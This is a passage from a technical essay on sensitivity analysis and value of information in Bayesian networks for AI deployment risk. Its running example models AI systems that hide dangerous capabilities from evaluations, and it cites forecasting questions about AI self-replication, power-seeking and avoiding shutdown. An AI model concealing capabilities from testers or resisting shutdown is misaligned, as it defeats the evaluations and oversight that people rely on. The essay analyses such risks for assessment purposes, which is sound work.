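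The increase depends mainly on concealing models also being more likely to cause harm when the safeguards fail. If the probability of harm after a safeguard failure were 0.10 for all dangerous models, the estimate would be only 0.612%. Even then, no link between evaluation results and safeguard failures could raise it above 0.716%, provided that the nine averages are right and harm depends only on the capability and the safeguards. The estimate would reach that limit only if safeguards failed on every dangerous model that passes the evaluation. A reviewer worried only about that link needs no further analysis. But the decision could change if the models that pass are also unusually harmful.

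### Comparing rival structures

With enough data, software can help choose between structures. Cugnata, Kenett and Salini look for a structure that is robust across several learning algorithms, and use resampled data to measure the strength of its arcs. According to RDocumentation, the R package bnlearn has a function that learns a Bayesian network from each of 200 resampled datasets by default, so the user can see how often each arc appears.

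AI risk modellers have no such dataset, but the package can also calculate arc strengths from a list of networks that the user supplies, with a weight for each. Several experts could draw diagrams separately, and the arcs that only some of them included would be worth testing. Agreement wouldn't prove that an arc is correct, though, because the experts might all have overlooked the same mechanism.

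An analyst can then average the headline estimates, weighting each by the probability that its structure is correct. If the only candidates are the original network and the one with concealment, the average reaches 1% when the network with concealment has about a 79% probability of being correct. That threshold works like a crossing value for a structure, and people can discuss whether the probability is above it without agreeing on an exact number.

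A structure that made the findings more likely should get more weight. But these two networks give an unflagged result the same probability, 0.76, so the evaluation can't help decide between them. The weights then depend only on judgment, and the analyst should report the separate estimates of 0.469% and 1.14% as well as their average. Jackson and colleagues include the use of multiple models among their open questions for AI risk modelling.

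Reviewers can test a network's structure without searching every possible alternative. Four variables can form 543 different networks and ten can form about 4 × 10¹⁸, even before anyone adds a hidden common cause, but most of these would be absurd. Reviewers can instead choose a short list of contested arcs, including missing ones. Testing ten of them one at a time takes ten changes to the network, and a computer can easily try all 1,024 combinations once someone has supplied the numbers.

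To find missing arcs, a modeller can write out the network's assumptions in plain words: "Once we know whether the model has the capability, the evaluation result tells us nothing more about its safeguards." Experts can dispute a sentence like this without knowing about Bayesian networks. For each disputed arc, the modeller should try extreme numbers first. If even those don't move the estimate across the threshold, as with the 0.716% limit, the modeller doesn't need to ask experts for precise ones. The quality of a short list of arcs depends on who writes it, so it should include suggestions from people who didn't build the model, especially about ways that a safeguard and the test that checks it could fail together.

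## How much the estimate depends on the evidence entered

The headline estimate of 0.469% depends on the finding that the evaluation did not flag this AI model, as well as on the network's arcs and tables. Without that finding, the same network gives 1.252%, which is above the 1% threshold.

"Sensitivity to evidence" can mean how far the estimate would move if someone withdrew a finding already entered, or how far it might move if someone made a new observation. O'Reilly's *13.2 Sensitivity analyses*, a chapter of a forensic science textbook, treats "sensitivity to findings" and "evidence sensitivity analysis" as the same thing, although many analysts use the first term only for new observations.

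*Relevance of Evidence in Bayesian Networks* (Meekes, Renooij and van der Gaag, 2015) shows how to use the diagram alone to identify two groups of variables: observed variables whose findings could affect the output if changed or removed, and unobserved variables that could affect it if observed. Every variable whose parameters can affect the output is in one of these groups or is the output itself, but some variables in the groups have parameters that can't affect it. Before anyone runs the evaluation in the example, its error rates don't affect the chance of harm, but its result will change that chance to either 3.73% or 0.469%.

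### Removing findings

The simplest test of an existing finding is to delete it and run the network again. *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Jensen 2013, dating from 1995) defines several terms for the results. A set of findings is important if the probability of the conclusion drops too far without it. It is sufficient if it supports the conclusion almost as well as all the findings together, and crucial if every sufficient set includes it. The user chooses the tolerances. Kjærulff adds that findings are redundant if the rest are sufficient, and counts rises in probability as well as drops.

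Suppose that testers also establish that the safeguards in the example hold.

| Findings kept | Headline estimate |
|---|---|
| Unflagged, safeguards hold | 0.127% |
| Safeguards hold | 0.210% |
| Unflagged | 0.469% |
| None | 1.252% |

If the analyst accepts changes of up to a factor of two, the finding about the safeguards is sufficient and the evaluation result is redundant. The safeguards finding is also crucial, because the estimate more than triples without it. But for a decision with a 1% threshold, neither finding is crucial, because either one alone keeps the estimate below 1%. Removing both raises it above 1%, so an analyst who removed findings only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the decision didn't depend on the evidence.

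Kjærulff gives a more extreme example. Mr Holmes finds his grass wet and wonders whether he left the sprinkler on. Both neighbours' lawns are dry, which makes rain unlikely, and the probability that he left it on is 0.9999. Ignoring either neighbour's lawn lowers this probability only to 0.988, so each observation is redundant with a tolerance of 2%, but ignoring both lowers it to 0.51.

Removing both findings in the table raises the probability of harm almost tenfold, from 0.13% to 1.25%. A test based on the probability of no harm would still treat both findings as redundant, because that probability falls only from 99.87% to 98.75%, which is within a 2% tolerance. For rare harms, the test should therefore use the ratio of the harm probabilities, or check whether the estimate crosses the threshold.

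Ten findings have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Jensen's paper describes a way to pass messages through a junction tree that gives the results for many of these subsets at once, including every set with one finding removed. He estimates that this will very seldom take more than twice as long as a standard calculation. The same method can be used to calculate what the estimate would have been if a finding had been different, for example if the evaluation had flagged the model (3.73%). A small risk model with a handful of findings doesn't need this method, since a computer can calculate the estimate for every subset.

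### Findings that fit badly together

Findings can also be wrong, or come from a situation that the modeller never considered. Updated probabilities seldom reveal this. In another of Kjærulff's examples, Holmes's burglar alarm goes off while a seismometer in his house shows no vibrations, though either a burglar or an earthquake should have caused some. The network gives burglary a probability of 0.38, which doesn't look odd.

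Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a measure that does reveal it. They reasoned that correct findings from a case the model covers should usually support each other, so they should be more likely to occur together than if they were independent. For findings x and y, the conflict is

conf(x, y) = log₂ [P(x) × P(y) / P(x and y)]

and a positive value is a warning. The alarm and the seismometer score 4.5. Kjærulff gives 3.0 for nearly the same case because he uses natural logarithms, so anyone who reports a conflict value should state the base.

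Jensen and colleagues tested the conflict measure on part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. They entered what one of its builders had given them as a complete set of normal findings for a thumb muscle, and the conflict was 23.3. By splitting the total into conflicts between smaller groups of findings, they traced the problem to one measurement, which the builder had given as 200 microvolts instead of the correct 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

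A positive conflict may also mean that the findings are right and the case is rare. A hypothesis can explain the conflict away if the findings multiply its probability by a factor whose base-2 logarithm exceeds the conflict. When Jensen and colleagues added a flood to the alarm network as a one-in-a-thousand event, the findings made it almost 50 times as likely. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is 5.6, which exceeds the conflict of 4.5, so Holmes should check for a flood before he concludes that the seismometer is faulty.

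In the running example, suppose testers find that the safeguards of the unflagged model have failed. The conflict is log₂ (0.76 × 0.18 / 0.092) = 0.57. The dangerous capability doesn't explain this conflict, because the two findings together raise its probability only from 20% to 22%. In the alternative network, where some dangerous models conceal what they can do, the conflict is 0.40, and the findings raise the probability of a dangerous, concealing model from 4% to 28%. The base-2 logarithm of that sevenfold increase is 2.8, which is larger than 0.40, so concealment could explain the conflict. This is a reason to take the alternative network more seriously, but it doesn't prove that the network is right.

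Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much significance to attach to a particular positive conflict value. A negative value does not rule out misleading findings, because a model that concealed its capability well enough to pass every test would produce findings that agreed perfectly. The findings of an unflagged evaluation and working safeguards have a conflict value of −0.10, whether or not the model is deceiving its testers.

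### What a new finding could do

The second kind of analysis, which software such as Netica calls "sensitivity to findings", ranks unobserved variables by how much observing them would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the output. One common measure is mutual information, and another is variance reduction. For a yes/no output with current probability p, it is

Var(estimate after the new finding) / [p(1 − p)]

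This ratio resembles a first-order Sobol index, but the analyst imagines learning the state of a variable instead of the correct value of a parameter. It also divides by the variance of whether harm occurs, rather than by the much smaller variance of the headline estimate.

For the unflagged model, the results are as follows.

| Variable learned | Possible estimates (chance of each) | Variance reduction | Mutual information |
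|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5.5% (5.3%) or 0.19% (94.7%) | 3.0% | 0.0080 bits |
| S | 2.96% (12.1%) or 0.13% (87.9%) | 1.8% | 0.0075 bits |

Both variables may be worth examining even though their variance reductions are small. Learning that the capability is present would multiply the estimate by almost twelve, and an unfavorable finding about either variable would raise it above the threshold.

The percentages are small because harm is rare. Even someone who knew every other variable in the network could not predict whether a harm with at most a 10% chance would happen this year, so most of the variance would remain. If p is the current estimate and q is the highest estimate any result could produce, the variance reduction is at most (q − p) / (1 − p), which is always less than q. Learning C can't raise the estimate above 5.5%, so it can remove at most about 5.1% of the variance. Before anyone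 ran the evaluation, its expected variance reduction would have been only 1.6%, yet its result changed the decision.

Mutual information has the same problem, because the uncertainty about harm is only 0.043 bits to begin with. Observing C removes 19% of that uncertainty on average, and observing S removes 17%, so C's clear lead over S almost disappears. The reduction from observing C is therefore 3% by one measure and 19% by the other. Both percentages are correct, but readers of a risk report will learn more from the possible estimates and their probabilities, which an analyst also needs to work out whether an observation is worth its cost.

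### Why a ranking of variables is not a ranking of parameters

Sensitivity to findings takes every number in the tables as given, so a list of influential variables doesn't show which numbers need better evidence, though people often read it that way. C scores 3.0% whether its prior probability of 0.2 comes from tests of ten thousand similar models or from one person's guess, so its place at the top of the list doesn't show that P(C) is poorly known. The evaluation drops off the list once its result is known, because nobody can learn it again, even though doubts about its detection rate gave it the third-longest bar in the tornado chart.

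Pollino, Woodberry and colleagues used both analyses on one network in *Parameterisation and evaluation of a Bayesian network* (2007), which describes a risk assessment for native fish in the Goulburn Catchment in Victoria, Australia. The network combined expert judgment with data to predict the future abundance and diversity of fish at 23 sites. The researchers thought it curious that earlier studies seemed to have used only one analysis or the other, since the two test different aspects of a network and can't replace each other.

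They calculated mutual information to measure sensitivity to findings, partly to check whether any variable had more or less influence than the experts expected, which could reveal a mistake in the arcs or tables. To measure sensitivity to parameters, they varied table entries from 0 to 1 and looked for curves with a surprising slope or direction. The analyses pointed to water temperature and altered river flow as the main influences on fish at four sites in the upper catchment. At the other sites, the main influences were the fish population's capacity to recover, flow, and other aspects of water quality such as murkiness and oxygen.

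The network was fairly insensitive to individual parameters. The most influential one was the chance of low fish abundance at one site when water quality, physical habitat and the population's capacity to recover were all poor and river flow was badly altered. That is the worst case for the fish, so a manager looking only at average conditions might never notice the parameter. The general insensitivity is only modestly reassuring, because the analysis changed one parameter at a time. The network's error rates on held-out cases were 5.8% for abundance and zero for diversity, but these add little reassurance because the researchers attributed them to how little the cases varied.

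### Evaluations that may understate capability

Both kinds of analysis usually treat a finding as certain. People may agree that the evaluation didn't flag the model but disagree about what that means, because a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. Removing the finding is a useful extreme case, but it discards the result even if the evaluation would have flagged most dangerous models.

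An intermediate option is to treat the result as weaker evidence. Jensen and colleagues mention in a footnote that their software accepts likelihoods as well as definite findings. The analyst enters how probable the observation would be in each state of a variable, and only the ratio of these probabilities affects the estimate. In the original table, dangerous models pass the evaluation 20% of the time and harmless ones 90% of the time, a ratio of 0.22. If the ratio were 1, a pass would not change the estimate.

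| Likelihood ratio of a pass | P(C) after the pass | Headline estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5.3% | 0.469% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.78% |
| 0.72 | 15.3% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.252% |

This is equivalent to lowering the detection rate, but it lets a reviewer discount one suspicious result without changing the table for every other model. To make the ratio concrete, suppose some dangerous models hide their capability and then look exactly like harmless ones. The headline estimate reaches 1% if 64% of dangerous models do this.

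Hidden capability also makes repeated testing less reassuring. Passing a second evaluation would lower the headline estimate from 0.469% to 0.255% if that evaluation had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's. But if 64% of dangerous models hide their capability, and do so every time, a second pass lowers the estimate only from 1.00% to 0.94%. An analyst who enters five similar evaluations as separate findings may be counting nearly the same evidence five times.

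Uncertainty about the test result itself needs different treatment. Suppose the test records are damaged and an analyst is "90% sure" that the evaluation didn't flag the model. If this means that the surviving records are nine times as likely after a pass as after a flag, the network combines that 9-to-1 ratio with its own probability of a pass and gives an estimate of 0.58%. If it means that the probability of a pass is 90% given all the evidence, the estimate is a weighted average of 0.469% and 3.73%, or 0.80%. The analyst should check which meaning the software uses before entering 0.9.

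None of these tests is possible if the evidence is built into a probability table instead of being entered as a finding. A modeller who followed Jackson and colleagues in basing a network's probabilities on evaluations might lower P(C) to 5.26% after the pass and leave the evaluation out of the network. The headline estimate would be the same, but a reviewer would have no finding to remove or weaken, and someone could later enter the same evaluation as new evidence and count it twice. It is safer to keep the prior probability and the evaluation result separate.

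## What it is worth to learn more before deciding

Someone who doubts the headline estimate of 0.469% could examine the AI model for the dangerous capability, inspect its safeguards or run another evaluation. The analyses so far show how much the results might move the estimate, but not whether getting them is worth the time and money. That depends on what the decision-maker would do differently after seeing them.

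### Adding a decision to the network

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two extra kinds of node. A decision node lists the options, and a value node gives the loss or benefit for each combination of option and outcome. An arc from a variable to a decision node means that the decision-maker will know the variable's state before choosing. Howard and Matheson described these diagrams in 1984.

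In the example, the decision is whether to deploy the AI model now or delay it for a year. Suppose serious harm is a loss of 1,000 units, a delay is a loss of 10, and a delayed model does no harm. Deploying has an expected loss of 1,000 × P(H), which is less than 10 when the chance of harm is below 1%, so these losses give the 1% threshold. After an unflagged evaluation, the expected loss from deploying is 4.69 units, so the decision-maker deploys. After a flag, it is 37.3 units, so the decision-maker delays.

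The diagram also shows what the evaluation was worth before anyone ran it. Without the arc from E to the decision, deploying would have an expected loss of 12.52, so the decision-maker would always delay and lose 10. With the arc, the decision-maker loses an average of 4.69 in the 76% of cases where the model goes unflagged and 10 in the other 24%, for an overall average of 5.97. The evaluation was therefore worth 4.03 units, and running it would have been a mistake if doing so added more than that to the expected loss.

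### Perfect and imperfect information

Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) in 1961. Howard called this kind of perfect knowledge "clairvoyance" in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory". EVPI is the expected loss of the best choice now, minus the expected loss if the decision-maker could learn the truth before choosing. If L(d) is the loss from option d,

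EVPI = min_d E[L(d)] − E[min_d L(d)]

Someone who knew whether harm would occur could avoid it by delaying, and so lose 10 units instead of 1,000. In the example, that knowledge is worth 0.00469 × (1,000 − 10) = 4.65 units. No real investigation could predict harm perfectly, so this is the most any investigation could be worth for this decision.

Partial EVPI is the value of learning only some of the unknowns, X, and averaging over the rest:

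partial EVPI(X) = min_d E[L(d)] − E_X[ min_d E[L(d) | X] ]

Health economists usually write these formulas with benefits instead of losses, so "max" replaces "min" and the order of the subtraction reverses. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) uses this form.

An examination that settled whether the model has the capability (C) would have a 5.26% chance of finding that it does. Deploying would then have an expected loss of 55 units, and delaying would save 45 of them. Otherwise the decision-maker would deploy anyway and save nothing, so learning C is worth 0.0526 × 45 = 2.37 units. There is a 12.1% chance of learning that the safeguards (S) have failed, which would save 19.6 units, so learning S is also worth 2.37 units.

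The two values are equal because the chance of harm is exactly at the 1% threshold if a model has the capability but its safeguards hold, or if it lacks the capability but its safeguards fail. Deploying and delaying are equally good in both cases. All the value comes from delaying models that have the capability and failed safeguards, and learning either fact is enough to justify the delay.

Changing the loss from a delay can change whether S or C is worth more to learn, even when the network and its probabilities stay the same. If the loss is only 8 units, it is better to delay in the mixed cases too. The more common mixed case is a harmless model with failed safeguards (9.5% against 2.6%), which inspecting the safeguards would find, so S is now worth more than C, 2.61 against 2.47. If the loss is 20, it is better to deploy in the mixed cases. A decision-maker who knew only that the safeguards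 had failed would then delay many harmless models needlessly, so C is worth more than S, 1.84 against 1.16.

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) applies the partial EVPI formula to imperfect evidence, with X as the result of the test or study. Suppose the developer could run a second evaluation with the same error rates as the first and independent errors. It would flag the model 13.7% of the time. A flag would raise the estimate to 1.82%, and delaying would then save 8.24 units. The second evaluation is therefore worth 1.13 units. It can't be worth more than the 2.37 units that learning C is worth, because it provides information about harm only through C.

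If 64% of dangerous models hide their capability from every evaluation of this kind, the headline estimate becomes 1.00% and learning C is worth 6.86 units, almost three times as much as before. But the second evaluation is now worth only 0.53 units. A developer in this position should look for a different way to test for the capability.

### Information value as a measure of sensitivity

Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, proposed ranking the inputs of medical decision models by EVPI. Other measures looked only at how likely an input was to change the decision, not at how much the decision-maker would gain from the change. That gain is often very small, so these measures could make a decision look far more sensitive than it was. EVPI includes both the probability of a change and the gain from it. In *A Bayesian approach to sensitivity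 analysis* (1999), Felli and Hazen recommended information value to health economists because it is closer to what a decision-maker cares about.

Under the three-point beliefs about P(C) and the chance of harm when safeguards fail on a dangerous model, deploying has an average expected loss of 4.73 units, so the decision-maker deploys.

| Parameter learned | Share of variance explained | Chance that the decision changes | Average saving if it does | Value of learning it |
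|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 47% | 10% | 1.55 | 0.155 |
| H if C and S | 30% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Both | 100% | 7.5% | 3.98 | 0.298 |

Each parameter has a 10% chance of changing the decision, but learning P(C) is worth about 30 times as much as learning the harm probability. If the harm probability turned out to be 0.30, the average headline estimate would be 1.005%, and delaying would save almost nothing. Studying the harm probability alone would waste money for this decision, despite its share of the variance and its long bar in the tornado chart.

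If the other parameters are right, learning more about a parameter is worth nothing when its crossing value lies outside its plausible range. This is true of the evaluation's detection rate, which has the third-longest bar but doesn't bring the estimate to 1% at any value in its range.

Learning both parameters is worth 0.298 units, well above the 0.160 total of their separate values, because a high value of one may not justify a delay once the other is known. If researchers learned only that P(C) was 0.5, the decision-maker would delay. There is a 25% chance that this would be a mistake, because the harm probability could be 0.02, and deploying would then have an expected loss of only 4.3 units. Learning both parameters avoids this mistake. Similarly, a harm probability of 0.30 justifies a delay only if P(C) is 0.5. An analyst who valued the parameters one at a time would have decided against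 studying the harm probability, even though learning it nearly doubles the value of a study of P(C).

Learning P(C) is worth only 0.155 units, against 2.37 for learning C, because it leaves the developer unsure about this particular model. But a better estimate of P(C) could help with decisions about every similar model, not just the one examined. If the estimate is worth 0.155 units each time, its total value exceeds that of a single examination after 16 decisions.

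The method also applies to disputed arcs. Suppose the decision-maker gives 30% probability to the alternative network, in which some dangerous models conceal what they can do, and 70% to the original. The average estimate is 0.67%, so the decision-maker deploys. Learning that the alternative was right would raise the estimate to 1.14%, and delaying would then save 1.45 units. Settling the dispute is therefore worth 0.3 × 1.45 = 0.43 units, more than learning both parameters exactly.

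### Computing the values

For a few yes/no variables, an analyst can run the network once for each possible answer and average the results. When many parameters have continuous distributions, the analyst needs simulation. EVPI is easy to calculate from the samples of an uncertainty analysis. The analyst finds the lowest loss among the options in each draw, averages these losses and subtracts that average from the expected loss of the best single option. *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) notes that this takes almost no extra computing time.

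Partial EVPI is harder to compute because the analyst has to average over everything the decision-maker would not learn. Nested simulation does this by drawing a value for the parameter of interest, drawing many values for the other parameters to find the best option, and repeating. With 1,000 draws at each level, this takes a million runs. If the parameters are correlated, the inner draws must come from the distribution of the other parameters given the value already drawn, as in the definition in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016). Using too few inner draws also makes information look more valuable than it is, because the analyst picks the option with the lowest average, which may be low by chance.

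Strong, Oakley and Brennan published a method in 2014 that needs much less computation, because it uses regression on the samples the analyst already has. To value P(C), for example, the analyst plots the expected loss from deploying against P(C) for every draw and fits a smooth curve. The height of the curve at a given P(C) estimates the expected loss from deploying if P(C) were known to equal that value. For each draw, the analyst takes the lower of this estimate and the cost of delay. The value of learning P(C) is the expected loss of the best current choice minus the average of these lower figures. The same samples work for every parameter. To value a pair of parameters, the analyst fits a surface instead of a curve.

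Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value*, compared the newer methods on a case study and concluded that regression was the best way to calculate partial EVPI efficiently. *Value of Information* (2017) extends this calculation to problems where the task is to estimate a quantity instead of choosing an action, and applies it using 150,000 samples. If the loss is the squared error of the estimate, partial EVPI is the expected reduction in variance, so someone who only has to report a number can correctly rank parameters by first-order Sobol index.

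Rare harms still need many samples. In the three-point example, about two-thirds of the value of learning both parameters comes from the case where both are at their highest. That case has a 1% probability, so 1,000 draws would include it only about ten times, and a smooth surface fitted to the draws might understate the harm there.

### Choosing several tests

The myopic, or greedy, way to choose among several tests is to buy the one with the highest value after costs, look at the result and repeat until no test is worth its price. Krause and Guestrin (2014) point out in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that many researchers have recommended this approach, although it generally offers no guarantee of a good result.

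The running example shows how greedy selection can fail. Suppose a delay means a loss of 60 units, which makes the threshold 6%. Finding the capability would raise the estimate only to 5.5%, and finding failed safeguards would raise it only to 2.96%. Neither finding alone could change the decision, so a greedy analyst would investigate neither. But if the capability is present and the safeguards have failed, the chance of harm is 10%, and delaying reduces the expected loss by 40 units. This combination has a probability of 0.0263, so learning both facts is worth 0.0263 × 40 = 1.05 units.

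Krause and Guestrin distinguish between choosing a fixed set of observations in advance and following a conditional plan, in which each result determines what to observe next. If examining the capability (C) and the safeguards (S) costs 0.5 units each, choosing both in advance leaves a net gain of only 0.05. A better plan is to examine C first and inspect S only if the capability is present, which happens about one time in nineteen. This plan costs 0.53 units on average and leaves a net gain of 0.53.

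Finding the best plan for a large network can be extremely hard. Krause and Guestrin give efficient algorithms for networks that form a chain, such as a series of temperature readings from one sensor. But they prove that choosing the best set of observations is NP^PP-complete, like parameter tuning, even in networks with at most one path between any two variables. Even calculating the decision value of a given set is hard in a network where one cause has many independent effects.

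Researchers have found partial solutions. According to *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2014), Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton proposed in 1993 a way to estimate the value of a given set of observations, with guarantees for large samples, but chose the sets with a rule of thumb. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) presents algorithms that almost always achieve nearly 63% or more of the best possible score. This guarantee relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an observation adds less when the analyst already has others. Reductions in uncertainty can have this property under suitable independence assumptions, but decision value may not. For example, when a delay costs 60 units, C is worth nothing alone but 1.05 to someone who will also learn S.

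These limits matter less for a risk model with five or six possible investigations, because a computer can try every set and, usually, every sensible order. Before rejecting an investigation that looks worthless alone, the analyst should at least calculate its value when paired with each of the others.

### The chance that the decision stays the same

A decision-maker may also want to know whether it is safe to stop gathering evidence. The same-decision probability is the probability that they would make the same choice after observing some further set of variables. Darwiche and Choi proposed it in 2010, and Chen, Choi and Darwiche published algorithms for it in 2014. In a medical example from *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021), the decision is whether to treat a patient as a smoker, with a threshold of 55%. The same-decision probability is 83.88%, so there is about a one-in-six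 chance that the further information would reverse the decision.

In the running example, the same-decision probability is 94.7% for learning C, 87.9% for learning S and 86.3% for a second evaluation. The second evaluation is therefore the most likely to change the decision, yet it is worth less than half as much as learning C or S. Felli and Hazen's criticism applies here, because the same-decision probability leaves out how bad the original decision would have been. For the 5.3% of models where learning C would change the decision, deploying has an expected loss of 55 units.

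The same-decision probability has the advantage of requiring only a risk threshold. People who can't agree on how large a loss to assign to a catastrophe may still agree on the risk at which they would stop a deployment. They can then use it to see how likely their decision is to stay the same after more evidence, but they also need to specify losses to judge whether another test is worth paying for.

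### Information-value scores for AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked which future events would most change people's minds about the risk of an AI catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) about events that would shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the suggested events into 75 precise questions.

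Eight superforecasters gave quick judgments on all 75 questions, which helped the researchers choose a shorter list. The forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers calculated how much each forecaster should expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty about extinction, as a percentage of the reduction from learning whether extinction would occur. This percentage is the mutual information divided by the current uncertainty, and is 19% for learning C in the running example.

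| Event | Superforecasters' average score |
|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel or other basic freedoms | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 1.59% |
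| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% |

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and the best of these scored 0.28%. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later events, they scored eleven times as high, but that difference was not statistically significant.

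The order of the questions in the table is much less reliable. No difference between individual questions was significant, and one person's answers could have a large effect on a score. The 3.55% score for the second event depends mainly on one superforecaster, whose own score was 25%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance of happening but would have raised their estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did.

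Eleven experts who were more worried about AI also rated some of the questions, with four to six answering each one. The experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. Their highest-scoring question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both highly capable and, by several measures, aligned with human intentions. It scored 14.7% among the experts and 0.37% among the superforecasters.

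In an earlier study from the institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for events that might bring the two sides together. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 over eight weeks in 2023, typically spending dozens of hours each. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

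One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Its median score was 1.35% in the concerned group and 0.90% among the sceptics. For a typical pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic, learning the answer would be expected to narrow their disagreement only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Scores were higher when each participant's most informative question was chosen individually, with medians of 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics.

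These scores measure changes in belief and don't account for a decision or its losses, so they are not EVPI in Howard's sense. In the running example, C would score 19% whatever the loss from a delay, yet learning C alone is worth nothing when that loss is 60 units. A regulator choosing a policy this year also can't wait for the answer to the top question in the table, which might not come until 2050. A "yes" would mean that AI had already killed more than a million people.

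The scores also don't measure the effects of policies. The question of whether the government would require testing before deployment had a median score of zero in both groups. But Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated such events as signs of what the world would be like, and a government might require testing because AI had become more dangerous. A testing requirement could lower the forecast risk by offering protection and raise it by signaling danger, and the two could cancel out. A legislator deciding whether to require testing needs an estimate of what the requirement would cause.

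The studies are still a good way to find questions that might be worth investigating, and asking experts what would change their minds clearly produced better questions than picking popular ones. To turn the scores into information values, researchers would have to ask what each person would do at different levels of risk and how bad a wrong choice would be.

### Whose losses, and which choices

The main objection to EVPI is that people don't agree on the losses. In the example, serious harm counts as 100 times as bad as a delay, but a developer, a customer and a member of the public might each choose a different ratio. Some would refuse to put deaths and lost revenue on the same scale.

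Part of this disagreement comes from who bears the losses. Suppose the developer would bear only 100 units of the harm, a tenth of the total, but all of the loss from delay. Its threshold is then 10%, and no combination of facts about C and S would make delay strictly better for it. Learning C is worth nothing to the developer and 2.37 units to a regulator who counts all the harm. The developer could therefore truthfully report that further testing had no value for its decision, even though the public would gain from the test, so the report needs to state whose losses it used.

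A value of zero also holds only for the options in the model. With a delay cost of 60 units, learning S alone is worth nothing if the only choices are to deploy or delay. Suppose the developer could also spend 4 units to make sure that the safeguards work. Without an inspection, it would still deploy without the repair, which is usually unnecessary. But if an inspection showed that the safeguards had failed, the repair would cut the expected loss from 29.6 units to 7.0, including the 4 units spent on it. Learning S is then worth 2.74 units. Before accepting that a test is worthless, a reviewer should ask what else the developer could do with the result.

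Some critics also doubt the probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that probability isn't always the best tool for AI risk, because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and possibly on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star could be between one in six and four in six, and a single number doesn't show that range.

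An analyst can calculate the value of information for a range of probabilities. As P(C) goes from 0.05 to 0.5 in the example, the value of learning C varies between 0.52 and 6.86 units. An examination costing 0.4 is worthwhile anywhere in this range, and one costing 8 never is. Whether an examination costing 3 is worthwhile depends on P(C), and the analyst should say so. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) develops this idea for sets of probability distributions, where the value also depends on the rule the decision-maker uses to choose among options.

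Disagreements about losses can be handled the same way. In the following table, the loss from harm stays at 1,000 units and the loss from delay varies, which changes the threshold.

| Cost of delay | Threshold | Learn C | Learn S | Learn both | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.04 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.63 | 2.97 | 3.11 | 1.81 |
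| 8 | 0.8% | 2.47 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 2% | 1.84 | 1.16 | 2.11 | 0 |
| 40 | 4% | 0.79 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 60 | 6% | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 0 |

Every column peaks when the threshold equals the headline estimate of 0.469%, because the decision-maker is then indifferent between the options. People with thresholds between 0.3% and 0.8% disagree about whether to deploy, but they can agree to inspect the safeguards before looking for the capability if the two checks cost about the same. Those with thresholds of 2% or more should ignore the second evaluation, and those with a threshold of 0.1% should delay without paying for any of these tests. Showing the whole table is better than choosing one ratio of losses for everyone.

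Thresholds can also show when a dispute about the model's structure matters. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) compares two models for detecting tampering, one with a pool that starts with 10 items and one with 20, and finds that they support the same decision for any threshold of 0.2592 or more. In the running example, the original network gives an estimate of 0.469% and the one with concealment gives 1.14%, so they lead to different decisions only for thresholds between those figures. Whether or not dangerous models conceal what they can do, the right decision is to delay at a threshold of 0.3% and to deploy at 3%.

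## What published AI risk models have reported

Few published AI risk models include a sensitivity analysis. The main exception is a set of nine cybersecurity models that SaferAI presented in December 2025 in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The models estimate how much economic damage attackers would cause in a year, with and without help from AI. SaferAI calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

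### How the nine models work

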